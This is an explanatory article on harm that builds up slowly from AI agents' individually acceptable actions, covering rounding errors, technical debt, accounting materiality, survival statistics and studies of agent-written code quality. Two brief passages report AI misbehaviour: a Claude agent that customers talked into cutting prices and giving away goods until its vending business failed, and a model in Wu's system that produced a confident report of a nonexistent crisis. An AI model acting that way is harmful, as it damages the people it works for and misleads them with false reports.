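# Slowly accumulating harm from AI agents when no single event reveals it

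## Harm that builds up without an event, and the terms needed to measure it

AI agents are programs, usually built on large language models, that carry out tasks by acting on other systems, such as by editing source code, updating records or posting entries to accounts. Slowly accumulating harm is the combined damage from many such actions, each of which a reviewer could accept on its own. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work through long tasks, describes unattended systems as accumulating "risk that no single step reveals". Another survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), gives gradual financial loss as an example of harm that can arrive late and be hard to attribute. Such harm is difficult to measure because the usual failure statistics start from a dated event, and there may not be one.

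### The Vancouver index, 1982–83

The pattern is older than AI. In January 1982 the Vancouver Stock Exchange launched a share index at 1000. On 25 November 1983 the index closed at 524.811. Over the weekend the exchange corrected an arithmetic error, and the index reopened at 1098.892. The error accounted for the entire 574.081-point difference.

A computer recalculated the index every time a share changed price and stored it to three decimal places, dropping the remaining digits instead of rounding. Kevin Quinn described the fault in the Wall Street Journal of 8 November 1983, in a passage that the legal blog post *Why Round When Truncating Is So Much Easier?* reprints. In his example, an index of 540.32567 became 540.325 instead of 540.326. He wrote that the index was recalculated 2,800 times on an average day.

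Each truncation lowered the index by less than 0.001 points. According to a book excerpt from O'Reilly, the computer updated the index by adding and subtracting changes in the stocks, so each new value included the previous value's error and the losses added up. If the exchange had computed every value directly from share prices, the index would never have been off by more than 0.001 points.

The size of the gap is easy to check. If the dropped digits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.001, the average loss is 0.0005 per recalculation. At 2,800 recalculations a day, the index loses 1.4 points a day, or 644 points over the roughly 460 trading days in 22 months. The true figure was 574, so this estimate is about 12 percent too high. The computer scientist Robert Floyd (1985), in an unpublished note on the case, used a slightly smaller loss, based on a Toronto Star report that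 the exchange calculated the index to four decimals and kept three. Only one digit is then dropped, and the average loss from dropping a fourth-place digit between 0 and 9 is 0.00045. This gives a total of 580 points. The match is this close partly by luck, because the daily count is a newspaper's round number, but no other cause is needed to explain the gap.

Floyd's extracts from the Star also show that the loss accelerated. A year after the start, the index stood at 725 when it should have been at 960, a gap of 235 points, or about 20 a month. It lost the other 339 points over the remaining ten months, about 34 a month. There was no reason for the average loss per recalculation to change, so the most likely explanation is that trading got busier and the index was recalculated more often.

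Rounding to the nearest thousandth would also have made an error at almost every step, but those errors would have been upward as often as downward. Over the roughly 1.3 million recalculations of those 22 months, independent errors of that size typically leave a gap of about 0.3 points. Truncation errors were always downward, so the gap grew in proportion to the number of steps.

Nobody could see the error by looking at the index either, because share prices were also moving. Even the correct index fell from 1000 to 960 in the first year, so readers of the published figure could not tell how much of its fall came from the market and how much from the arithmetic error.

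The case supplies a counterpart for each of the basic terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the Vancouver index |
|---|---|---|
| Agent action | One change that an AI agent makes to something that lasts, such as a code commit, a record edit or a ledger entry | One recalculation, by an ordinary program |
| Increment | The small amount of harm that one action adds | About 0.0005 points |
| Level | The total accumulated harm present at a given time, after repairs | 574.081 points on 25 November 1983 |
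| Slope | How fast the level rises, per week or per action | About 6 points a week on average, or 0.0005 per recalculation |
| Repair | Any action that lowers the level, whether or not anyone meant it to | The correction of November 1983 |

In symbols, if agents have taken *n* actions by time *t*, with increments *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and repairs have removed a total of *R*(*t*), the level is

*L*(*t*) = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ − *R*(*t*).

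The slope per week and the slope per action can change by different amounts. In Vancouver, the weekly slope rose while the slope per recalculation presumably stayed the same. The weekly slope also doubles when an agent does twice as much work of the same quality.

The exchange could have found the gap at any time by calculating the index from share prices and comparing the two values. Comparing a record with an independent source to find the total discrepancy is called *reconciliation*. A *safeguard* is a check, limit or approval step meant to prevent or reduce harm from agent actions. A nightly reconciliation, with a rule that someone must explain any gap above half a point, would have been a safeguard. The index was losing about a point a day, so this check would have revealed the error within a day or so.

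### Code, data and accounts

In software, this accumulating harm is called technical debt. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, the programmer Ward Cunningham (1992) compared shipping a first version of code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up the work if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code, and the time they spend struggling with code that is not quite right is the interest. Cunningham said such code may work well and be "completely acceptable to the customer", but too much of it can make a program unmanageable. A seminar of specialists later defined technical debt as choices in design or programming that bring a quick benefit but can make later changes more costly or impossible (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016, *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering*).

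Suppose an agent needs a function to format dates and writes a new one without looking for the existing one. The new function is correct and passes its tests. After the agent has done this twenty times, the program holds twenty-one versions, and a change in the date format means finding and editing all of them. In the language of debt, the principal is the work it would take to merge the copies today, which corresponds to the level. The interest is the extra work the copies cause for as long as they remain. Interest depends on the level, so a team can still be doing that extra work long after the agent has stopped adding copies and the slope has dropped to zero.

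Engineers cannot directly measure how much technical debt a program has. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Reframing Technical Debt* (2024), a workshop summary, reports that much of the debt in old systems is many years old, undocumented, and located in design decisions that source code analysis cannot find. The participants concluded that no single metric captures technical debt. Engineers therefore use an *indicator*, a measurable quantity, such as code duplication, that stands in for harm that is hard to measure. Indicators can also change for harmless reasons, which limits any alarm based on them. Such an alarm has a *detection delay*, the time between the start of a change and the alarm, and a *false-alarm interval*, the average time it runs before going off when nothing has changed. Making a given detector more sensitive shortens both.

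Stored data decay in a different way. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) uses the term "data decay" for data that slowly become corrupted as many non-critical failures build up in the device that stores them. For agents a broader sense is more useful, in which records drift away from the facts they describe, either because someone wrote them wrongly or because the facts changed. A formula by Heinrich and colleagues, which *Metric Hub* (2026) includes in a library of data quality measures, covers the second cause. It estimates the probability that a stored value is still valid as

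exp(−decline rate × age).

If addresses go out of date at a rate of 0.1 a year, a figure invented for this example, a three-year-old address has a probability of exp(−0.3), or 0.74, of being right, and about 2,600 of 10,000 such addresses would be expected to be wrong. The result depends heavily on the decline rate, which someone has to choose. Records also go out of date without any agent involved, so the harm due to an agent is the difference between the level of error with the agent at work and the level without it. This difference can be negative, since agents also correct records. In *QTrail-DB* (2023), a design for databases that track the quality of their own records, an operation on a record may lower its quality score, and a correction may raise it again.

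The remaining case is drift in a financial position, which is what an account holds or owes, such as cash, goods in stock or a sum in foreign currency. A position drifts when many small entries move it away from what its owner wants. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, describes a Claude agent from Anthropic that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away goods, until the business went broke.

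### Harm found late and harm without a date

Slowly accumulating harm differs from ordinary damage that people notice late. Suppose an agent deletes a backup in March and the company finds out in September. This harm has a date of occurrence, in March, and a *discovery event*, a dated moment at which someone learns that a particular harm has occurred. The harm was already complete during the six months in between, so anyone who looked in April would have found the same backup missing.

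Accumulated duplication involves no single harmful event that could be dated, either by when it happened or by when someone discovered it. The version history records when each copy of the date function was committed, but no single commit took the program from healthy to harmed. An engineer who complains in September that the code has become hard to change has noticed a condition that was less extensive in August and will be more extensive in October.

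A practical way to tell the two apart is to undo one action and see how much harm remains. Undoing the deletion restores the whole backup, but undoing any one of the commits that added a date function still leaves nineteen of the twenty unnecessary copies.

Rounding errors have caused harm both through a single event and through slow accumulation. *The Deadly Consequences of Rounding Errors* (Varshney, 2019) describes a case of each. In the April 1992 election in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, the Green Party needed 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament and had 4.97. A program rounded the figure up to 5, and officials published a result that gave the Greens seats. The single error was found soon afterwards, and correcting it gave the Social Democrats one more seat and a majority. The error in the Vancouver index built up over more than a million truncations, none of which was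 worth correcting on its own.

In a mixed case between these, the level is the sum of small, discrete errors that nobody records. In an invented example, an agent posts 3,000 invoices a month and puts one in 200 into the wrong account, which makes 15 errors a month, or 180 a year. Each is wrong from the moment it is posted, and an auditor with enough time could find and date them all. Nobody does, so the company sees only the total discrepancy when it reconciles its books. For measurement, this behaves like accumulated harm, but the dates are missing only because of audit costs and poor record-keeping, and better logs would supply them. With duplication, even a perfect log would not contain a day on which the harm happened.

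Accumulated harm can also end in an event. Varshney recounts how a Patriot air-defence system in Saudi Arabia kept time with a truncated value for a tenth of a second. The tiny error grew until the system miscalculated the position of an incoming missile by more than 500 metres. The missile struck a barracks in February 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. Unlike the strike, the growth of the clock error has no exact date, and neither do the losses that led up to the vending venture's collapse.

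### Survival methods

*Survival methods* are statistical methods for estimating the time until an event. They come from medicine, where the event is often death, and engineers use them to study machine failure. They are an obvious choice for AI as well. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) note in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that reliability data on whole AI systems usually take the form of times to an event, such as a self-driving car disengaging from autonomous driving during a test. They suggest that time can be measured in miles driven for cars and in calls for an algorithm. For an agent, one could count actions.

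The *event time*, written *T*, is the time from the start of observation until the event. The *survivor function* *S*(*t*) is the probability that *T* is greater than *t*, meaning that the event has not happened by time *t*. The *hazard* at time *t* is the rate at which the event happens among deployments that have not yet had it. Formally, it is the probability that the event happens in a very short interval after *t*, given that it has not happened before *t*, divided by the length of the interval. A hazard of 0.05 a week means that, of 100 deployments still free of the event on Monday, about five will have it by the next Monday.

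Studies usually end before every subject has had the event. *Censoring* occurs when observation stops before anyone has seen the event, leaving only a bound on its time. This happens when a patient moves away, or when researchers stop a program that is taking too long, as in *Too much information*, a study of software that solves logical formulas. If observation of a deployment stops at week 6 without an event, we know only that its event time is greater than 6 weeks. Discarding that deployment would waste six weeks of evidence, and counting it as a failure at week 6 would be false.

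The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which dates from 1958, includes such cases for as long as they are observed. For each time *t*ᵢ when events occur, *n*ᵢ is the number of subjects still under observation and free of the event just beforehand, and *d*ᵢ is the number of events at that time. The estimate of *S*(*t*) is the product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all event times up to *t*.

In this invented example, an agent has five deployments, and the event is the first deletion of a backup. The event occurs in two deployments, at weeks 4 and 9. The other three are observed until weeks 6, 12 and 12, and the event does not occur in that time.

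| Week | What happens | Under observation just before | Factor | Estimate of *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One event | 5 | 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Observation of one deployment ends | 4 | none | 0.80 |
| 9 | One event | 3 | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 12 | Observation of two deployments ends | 2 | none | 0.53 |

The estimate stays at 0.80 when one deployment is censored at week 6, but only three deployments remain under observation by week 9. Each accounts for a third of the 0.80, or 0.267, so the event at week 9 lowers the estimate by that amount, to 0.53. This result lies between those of two cruder methods. Counting the censored deployment as free of the event through week 12 would give three out of five, or 0.60, and counting it as a failure would give two out of five, or 0.40.

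The calculation assumes that deployments leaving early have the same prospects as those that stay. The medical tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* calls this uninformative censoring. If the operator had shut down the week-6 deployment because the agent was becoming careless with files, 0.53 would probably be too high.

A deleted backup suits this method because everyone can agree on whether and when the deletion happened. For duplicated code or a drifting index, an analyst has to define the event, normally as a *threshold crossing*, by choosing a limit and recording when the level first reaches it. If the loss was steady within each of the two periods, the Star's figures put the gap in the Vancouver index at 100 points around the middle of 1982 and 300 points around March 1983. Either date could serve as the event time, although the computer did nothing different on those dates from what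 it had done since the first day.

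## How changes that each pass review add up to harm

Safeguards on agent actions usually check one action at a time. A reviewer decides whether an edit or an entry is acceptable, then moves on to the next. Each decision can be reasonable while the total harm keeps rising. The simplest reason is that the reviewer checks each change against a limit, but nobody checks the total.

### Small errors in company accounts

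Accountants faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Companies only have to correct *material* errors in their accounts, meaning those that would probably affect the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. To decide whether an error was material, US companies used to measure it in two ways that could give very different answers. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares them with an example.

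Every year a company records $20 of expenses it does not owe and adds the same $20 to its balance sheet as a debt. After five years, the balance sheet shows $100 of debt that does not exist. In each of the first four years, the company judges the error immaterial and does not correct it. In the fifth year, it has to decide how large the error is.

The *rollover* method measures how much the error changed during the year. It gives $20, the part that arose in this year's income statement. The *iron curtain* method measures the total error at the end of the year and gives $100, the amount needed to correct the balance sheet.

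Suppose any error above $50 is material. Under rollover, the company could repeat this error forever, because it never exceeds $20 a year. Under iron curtain, the error becomes material in the third year, when the total reaches $60. The SEC staff knew of companies that had relied on rollover until the false item was so large that removing it would have distorted a year's income. Some of these companies concluded that it should stay on the balance sheet permanently.

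Iron curtain can miss errors too. If the company removes the whole $100 in year five, the balance sheet is correct at the end of the year and an iron curtain check shows no error. But $80 of that correction belongs to earlier years, so this year's expenses are $80 too low and the profit is $80 too high, which only rollover would show. The SEC staff therefore want companies to use both methods, and to adjust their accounts if either figure is material. If the $80 distortion would be material, the company should correct the earlier years' accounts instead, even though the errors in them were immaterial at the time.

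In the bulletin's other example, rollover gives the larger figure. A company books $110 of sales a year too early, and at the end of the next year it does the same with $50. The level of error has fallen from $110 to $50, so iron curtain gives $50. Rollover gives $60, because the second year's revenue omits the $110 booked the year before and includes $50 from the year after, which makes it $60 too low.

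With agents too, it is useful to measure both how many problems exist and how many are being added. If an agent adds 30 duplicate functions in a week and engineers remove 30, the total has not changed, but the engineers have spent the week cleaning up. Someone who tracked only the total would miss this, but the total is still needed to know how many duplicates the program contains.

The bulletin is the SEC staff's interpretation, not a formal rule, but many companies acted on it. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108 Disclosures*, Keune and Johnstone counted 355 companies that disclosed and corrected 792 old misstatements in accounts filed between November 2006 and February 2008. Auditors also have to add errors up. *AS 2810*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, requires them to track every misstatement they find unless it is "clearly trivial", and an error counts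 as trivial only if it is inconsequential both alone and together with others.

Reviewing code is usually closer to rollover. On sites such as GitHub, a programmer or agent submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits that the project can accept or reject, and the reviewer sees which lines it would add and remove. The reviewer is comparing the edits with the program as earlier changes left it, so the baseline already includes any harm those changes did, and the reviewer can mistake a test that one of them broke for an old problem.

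### Copies that do harm later

The harm from a change can also depend on other changes. In an invented example, an online shop has a function that adds 20 percent sales tax at the checkout, and an agent writes a second one for invoices. When the tax rises to 21 percent, a programmer updates the checkout function without knowing about the other, and customers get invoices that don't match what they paid. The reviewers who accepted the second function and the new tax rate both saw correct code. If the agent had reused the original function, the programmer's edit would have been enough.

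The more copies there are, the less likely a programmer is to correct them all. Suppose the programmer has a 90 percent chance of finding each additional copy, independently of the others. With one additional copy, there is a 10 percent chance that an outdated version remains. With twenty, as in the earlier date function example, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

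Human programmers also copy code and often lose track of the copies. *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2009, looked for the consequences in five systems, four of which belonged to German insurance companies. It found 1,427 groups of similar code. In 724 of these groups, the copies differed by more than names and layout. The systems' developers said the differences were unintentional in 203 groups, and that 107 of those groups contained faults. Seventeen of the faults could crash the system or lose data.

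The result varied with how aware developers were of the copies. In an old insurance system written in Cobol, only 10 percent of the differing groups that developers rated differed unintentionally, against an average of 28 percent across the five systems. Its maintainers routinely searched for duplicates when they changed code. Juergens and colleagues did not choose the five systems at random, and they cite earlier research with mixed results, including a study that found no systematic link between copying and how easy code is to change. But even a modest fault rate matters because copies are so common. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) reports that they often make up 20 to 30 percent of a system.

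There is some evidence that agents write more redundant code than people do. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, studied 617 pull requests to crewAI, a software project written in Python. They used a model to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes would have similar vectors even if their wording differed. For each pull request, they then calculated

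max cos(*v*(*f*), *v*(*g*)),

where *f* is any function that the pull request adds, *g* is any function already in the program, and *v* gives the vector. The score is thus the similarity of the closest match between new and existing code. They left out functions that the author had merely moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, while ordinary measures such as the number of added lines barely differed.

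Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments from a larger set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' work scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness, while those on people's work scored higher for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers concluded that plausible-looking code can hide redundancy from reviewers, letting technical debt build up unnoticed.

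The data support the first half of this claim better than the second. The redundancy data come from one project and the sentiment data from many, so they do not show how reviewers reacted to the redundant pull requests. A polite reviewer may also have asked for the duplicate code to be removed. The redundancy score keeps only the closest match, so a pull request that adds many functions has more chances to score high than one that adds few. An average similarity of 0.287 does not mean that 29 percent of the code is duplicated. The sentiment classifier was trained on general English and may misread technical comments.

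The pull requests came from a collection first released in 2025, but newer models also duplicate code. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3 on 75 series of five programming tasks, in which each task built on the code the agent had left behind. They looked for cases where an agent rewrote most of the logic of a function it could have called. The share of series containing such a copy rose from 13.8 percent after the first task to 50.8 percent after the fifth, while the share of tests passed hardly changed.

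A series counts as duplicated from its first copy onward, so this figure could only rise. If the chance of a first copy had stayed at 13.8 percent in every task, 52 percent of the series (1 − 0.862⁵) would have contained one by the end. A constant rate of duplication that nobody repairs is therefore enough to produce the rise, even if agents don't get worse from task to task.

Copies may also lead to more copies. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that agents treat duplicated logic as an example to follow and copy it again. If so, duplication would speed up as copies accumulate. GitHub gives no measurements of this, and the figures from Ma and colleagues can't confirm it or rule it out, because they record only whether a series contains a copy, not how many.

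A reviewer can object to a duplicate only if they know the original exists, and it is often in a file that the pull request does not touch. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing functions, files and other items outside the change. He found such names in 6.5 percent of the comments. The search missed many references and included some false ones. Correcting for both with error rates that Farrag measured on a small sample raises the figure to about 9 percent. This is an upper limit on the share of comments that point out duplicates in this way, because some concern conventions to follow or other files to update. Some reviewers may also have checked for duplicates, found none and written nothing.

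### Warnings that do not reach anyone

Sometimes a system registers an error, but nobody receives a message they can act on. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in which a personal-assistant agent system with about 40 scheduled jobs was failing while its automated checks reported no problem. The incidents were recorded over eight weeks, from April to June 2026, and included at least 28 cases in which an error signal never reached a person in usable form. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, and in about 70 percent of cases someone noticed by reading the system's output.

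In one incident, an evening summary failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because the system had used up its free quota with a model provider. One program put this explanation inside a more general error message, the next did not read the details, and a third passed on only the error code and a standard phrase. Each step was reasonable by itself, but the final message was useless for finding the cause. In another case, error messages ended up in a file meant to hold research notes for a language model. The model wrote a confident analysis of a platform crisis that had never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a normal report.

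This is Wu's own account of a single system that Wu designed and runs. Wu and an AI assistant, Anthropic's Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The log leaves out problems that automated tests caught early, so it cannot be used to judge how well those tests work overall. It also leaves out failures that were still hidden when the study ended, so the failures that went unnoticed the longest may be missing.

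Unlike accumulated harm, these silent failures happened on specific dates, as did the deletion of the backup described earlier. In the 60-day incident, backups failed because the operating system denied access to an external disk, and a good enough log would show when the first one failed.

A silent failure can disable a safeguard and let harm accumulate. Wu found that 67 automated checks had been running an empty piece of code for months and passing every time. Wu discovered the fault after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which still passed. Anything those 67 checks were supposed to limit could have built up during those months.

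### What reviewers of single changes catch

Many changes by agents get no recorded review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects. They found no review for 61 percent, and a person took part in reviewing only 16 percent. Projects that received pull requests from both agents and people reviewed them at similar rates. In those projects, 29 percent of the agents' pull requests and 35 percent of the people's had no review, and a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of each. But about a quarter of the human comments on the agents' pull requests there were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something.

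When reviewers do comment, they find many problems that are visible in a single change. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests by theme. The largest group, 38.5 percent, concerned new features, logic and whether the code worked. Another 14 percent asked for simpler code or the removal of redundant parts, and 2.9 percent were about security. Security was the main theme in 5.6 percent of rejected pull requests and 3.1 percent of accepted ones, which suggests that some of these comments stopped bad changes. The model's labels matched a human's for 79 percent of the comments tested. AI reviewers probably wrote many of the comments, since they wrote 72 percent of those that Duma and colleagues counted in the same collection.

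Reviewers can also catch duplication if they look outside the change. Farrag describes a case in which the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", referring to an existing function in another file. GitHub recommends a quick search for an existing equivalent whenever an agent adds a helper function, and allows two minutes of a ten-minute review for the search. If one exists, the reviewer should insist on merging the two functions before accepting the change.

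Rejecting large increments also slows accumulation. If a limit of *c* on each increment is reliable, *n* actions can add at most *n* × *c* to the level. In the SEC's example, with the illustrative limit of $50, a single new error of $60 would fail in its first year under either method. The error of $20 a year stays below a limit on each increment however long the company keeps making it, and only a limit on the total would stop it.

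## Code that agents extend again and again

Ma and colleagues recorded whether an agent had copied a function, but not how much poor code the whole program contained. Other researchers have scored entire programs as agents extended them, or tracked individual flaws through the history of public projects. A rising score is evidence of harm only if the code also becomes harder or riskier to change. Experiments testing this link have supported the usual indicators less than their wide use would suggest.

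### Scoring a program after every extension

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, an agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its existing code, but no record of its earlier conversation. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for pieces of text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have a lot to rewrite.

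The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design, and it never sees the tests. A poor early choice stays in the program until the agent replaces it. Some other benchmarks substitute a clean reference solution between tasks, which stops harm from building up.

The researchers calculated two indicators after every checkpoint. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of decision points plus one. Each function *f* has a mass of

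mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where CC is the cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of source lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Here is an invented program with four functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the search rules | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| Search a file | 10 | 49 | 10 × 7 = 70 |
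| Sort the results | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Print the results | 2 | 49 | 2 × 7 = 14 |

Only the first function is above 10, so erosion is 96/200, or 48 percent. If an agent adds one more condition to an existing line of the second function, that function's complexity rises to 11 and its mass to 77. All of that mass now counts, so erosion jumps to 173/207, or 84 percent, even though the program has hardly changed. Such jumps matter less in a large program, but in a small one a single edit can account for most of a rise in erosion.

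*Verbosity* is the share of a program's lines that duplicate other code in it or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. A line that does both counts once. If 50 lines of a 200-line program match a pattern and 40 are duplicates, including 20 that also match a pattern, verbosity is (50 + 40 − 20)/200, or 35 percent.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5. Newer models have since replaced all 15. Erosion rose in 77 percent of trajectories (one agent's run through one problem) and verbosity in 75.5 percent. No agent solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8 percent of checkpoints.

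In one run with Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 by the eighth checkpoint. The agent had replaced the standard tool for reading command-line options with a separate pair of branches for each of seven options. The pairs were nearly identical, but the agent never moved their logic into a shared function.

Both indicators are shares, so they understate how fast the total amount of redundant or complex code grows. A program that doubles in length at constant verbosity has twice as many redundant lines. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7 over the course of a problem, which is a much steeper increase than the change in erosion.

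### Agents' programs and human repositories

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, and sampled up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Rise in erosion per step | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |
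| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Verbosity also increased in most human projects, nearly as often as in the agents' programs. The two groups differed more in how much it increased.

However, the steps are not equal amounts of work. An agent's step is a new specification for a program started only a few checkpoints earlier, while a repository's step is the gap between two sampled commits, often in a large program where one change can barely shift a percentage. The human slopes are also medians. The agents' code may well deteriorate faster, but the fivefold difference in the erosion slope does not measure how much faster it deteriorates for the same work.

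The difference in average erosion between agent and human code is harder to explain by the type of project, because hobby repositories scored 33 percent and the most popular ones 37 percent. But repeated extension did not cause most of the difference between agents and humans. A problem has 5.4 checkpoints on average, so a typical run includes four or five extensions, which add about 12 points at 2.6 points each. If the agents' average of 68 percent falls near the middle of a run, their programs start at about 62 percent. On this rough estimate, the first version of an agent's program is already far more eroded than the average human repository.

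Some of the human repositories probably also contain code written by agents. In 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, the median shift after that date was 0.2 points for verbosity and 1.4 points for erosion, which is about half the erosion an agent adds in one checkpoint.

### Instructions that lower the starting level

If an agent writes poor code because nobody asked for good code, better instructions should help. The 15 models had worked from a minimal prompt that told them only to implement the specification. Orlanski and colleagues tested two other prompts on GPT 5.3 Codex, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. The "anti-slop" prompt told agents to avoid very large functions, deep nesting, unnecessary checks and similar faults. The "plan-first" prompt told them to plan before writing and to tidy up afterwards. Agents received these instructions at every checkpoint.

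The abstract of the paper's May 2026 version gives a reduction of up to a third in initial verbosity and erosion, but a summary later in the paper gives up to 34.8 percent for verbosity and 62.3 percent for erosion. The results for each model, averaged over whole runs, match the later figures better.

| Model | Erosion, minimal prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Verbosity, minimal prompt | Verbosity, anti-slop |
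|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 64% | 42% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT 5.4 | 51% | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| GPT 5.5 | 49% | 21% | 32% | 21% |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's code was less eroded than the average human repository. But the prompts had little effect on how fast quality declined, which was still an average of 1.3 points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last. With only three models, this exception leaves open whether a prompt can slow or stop the decline.

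Starting with less erosion still helps. The prompt lowered GPT 5.5's erosion by 28 points. At the average agent's slope of 2.6 points per checkpoint, losing that advantage would take about 11 checkpoints, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight. In a project that agents extend for years, the advantage would disappear early.

This result may arise partly because verbosity combines two kinds of waste, wasteful patterns and duplicated lines. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, 24.9 percent of the lines in GPT 5.5's code matched a wasteful pattern and only 4.7 percent were duplicates. The leaderboard's total for verbosity, 26.9 percent, is lower than the 32 percent in the paper, so the split is a rough guide. Style therefore accounted for most of the verbosity, but copying accounted for most of its growth. Across the 15 models, duplication rose by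 96 percent over a problem, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by 0.3 percent. The anti-slop prompt lists many faults of style but does not mention copying. It even warns against writing "a ton of helper methods", a common way to avoid copies. A prompt that told agents to search for existing code and merge duplicates might do more to slow the growth, but neither of the two tested prompts did this.

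The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1 percent on average. The share of checkpoints at which every test passed fell by 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with plan-first. For GPT 5.5 with the anti-slop prompt, that share fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. The anti-slop prompt lists some of the faults that the indicators count, such as variables used only once. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from agents avoiding the listed patterns rather than from their code becoming easier to extend.

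### Flaws that disappear from public projects

Benchmark programs have no users or maintainers who might clean them up. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied real projects. The October 2026 version of their study covers 302,579 commits in 6,299 public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They included a commit only if its metadata named one of five assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin) as an author or co-author. The study therefore misses AI-assisted work that people did not label, and some of the labelled commits include human edits.

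To find the flaws that a commit introduced, the researchers ran automatic code checkers on each changed file as it was just before and just after the commit. They matched warnings between the two versions if they had the same rule and message and were on the same or a nearby line. They allowed nearby lines because adding code to a file moves the old flaws below it. They counted an unmatched warning in the old version as fixed, and one in the new version as introduced only if it was on a line that the commit had changed.

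Suppose a file has warnings about an unused variable on line 40 and a missing timeout on line 80. An agent adds three lines near the top, deletes the variable and adds a function that uses an undefined name on line 100. The new version has warnings about the timeout on line 82 and the undefined name on line 100. The timeout warnings in the two versions match, so the commit counts as fixing one flaw, the unused variable, and adding another, the undefined name.

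This method found 484,366 introduced flaws. Of these, 89.3 percent were *code smells*, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, such as unused variables or code that catches every possible error and ignores it. Another 6.0 percent were correctness problems and 4.7 percent were security problems. Only 9.1 percent of commits introduced any flaw, and those commits averaged 17.5 flaws each, so a modest number of very bad commits can account for most of the total. In a hand check of 99 flaws, about 14 percent were false warnings.

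Liu and colleagues then searched for each flaw in the latest revision of its project. Of the 464,900 flaws they could track, 105,364 (22.7 percent) were still there. The share barely varied with age. It was 21.3 percent for flaws less than three months old and 22.8 percent for those older than nine months. Most flaws that disappear may therefore do so early, but the older commits came from different projects and tools, so the age groups do not follow one set of flaws over time.

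It would be a mistake to conclude that developers had repaired the other 77 percent. The researchers looked for the same rule in similar surrounding code in the same file, following the file if someone had renamed it. A flaw could fail that test in several ways:

- A developer corrected it. In the web-scraping project Firecrawl, a maintainer removed an undefined variable 42 days after Devin had introduced it.
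- Someone deleted the file or the function for an unrelated reason. The flaw is gone, which lowers the level, but nobody had to notice it.
- Someone moved the function to another file, and the flaw went with it.
- Someone rewrote the function and made a different mistake. The old flaw counts as gone, although the code may be no better.
- Someone edited the lines around it so heavily that the search no longer recognised it.

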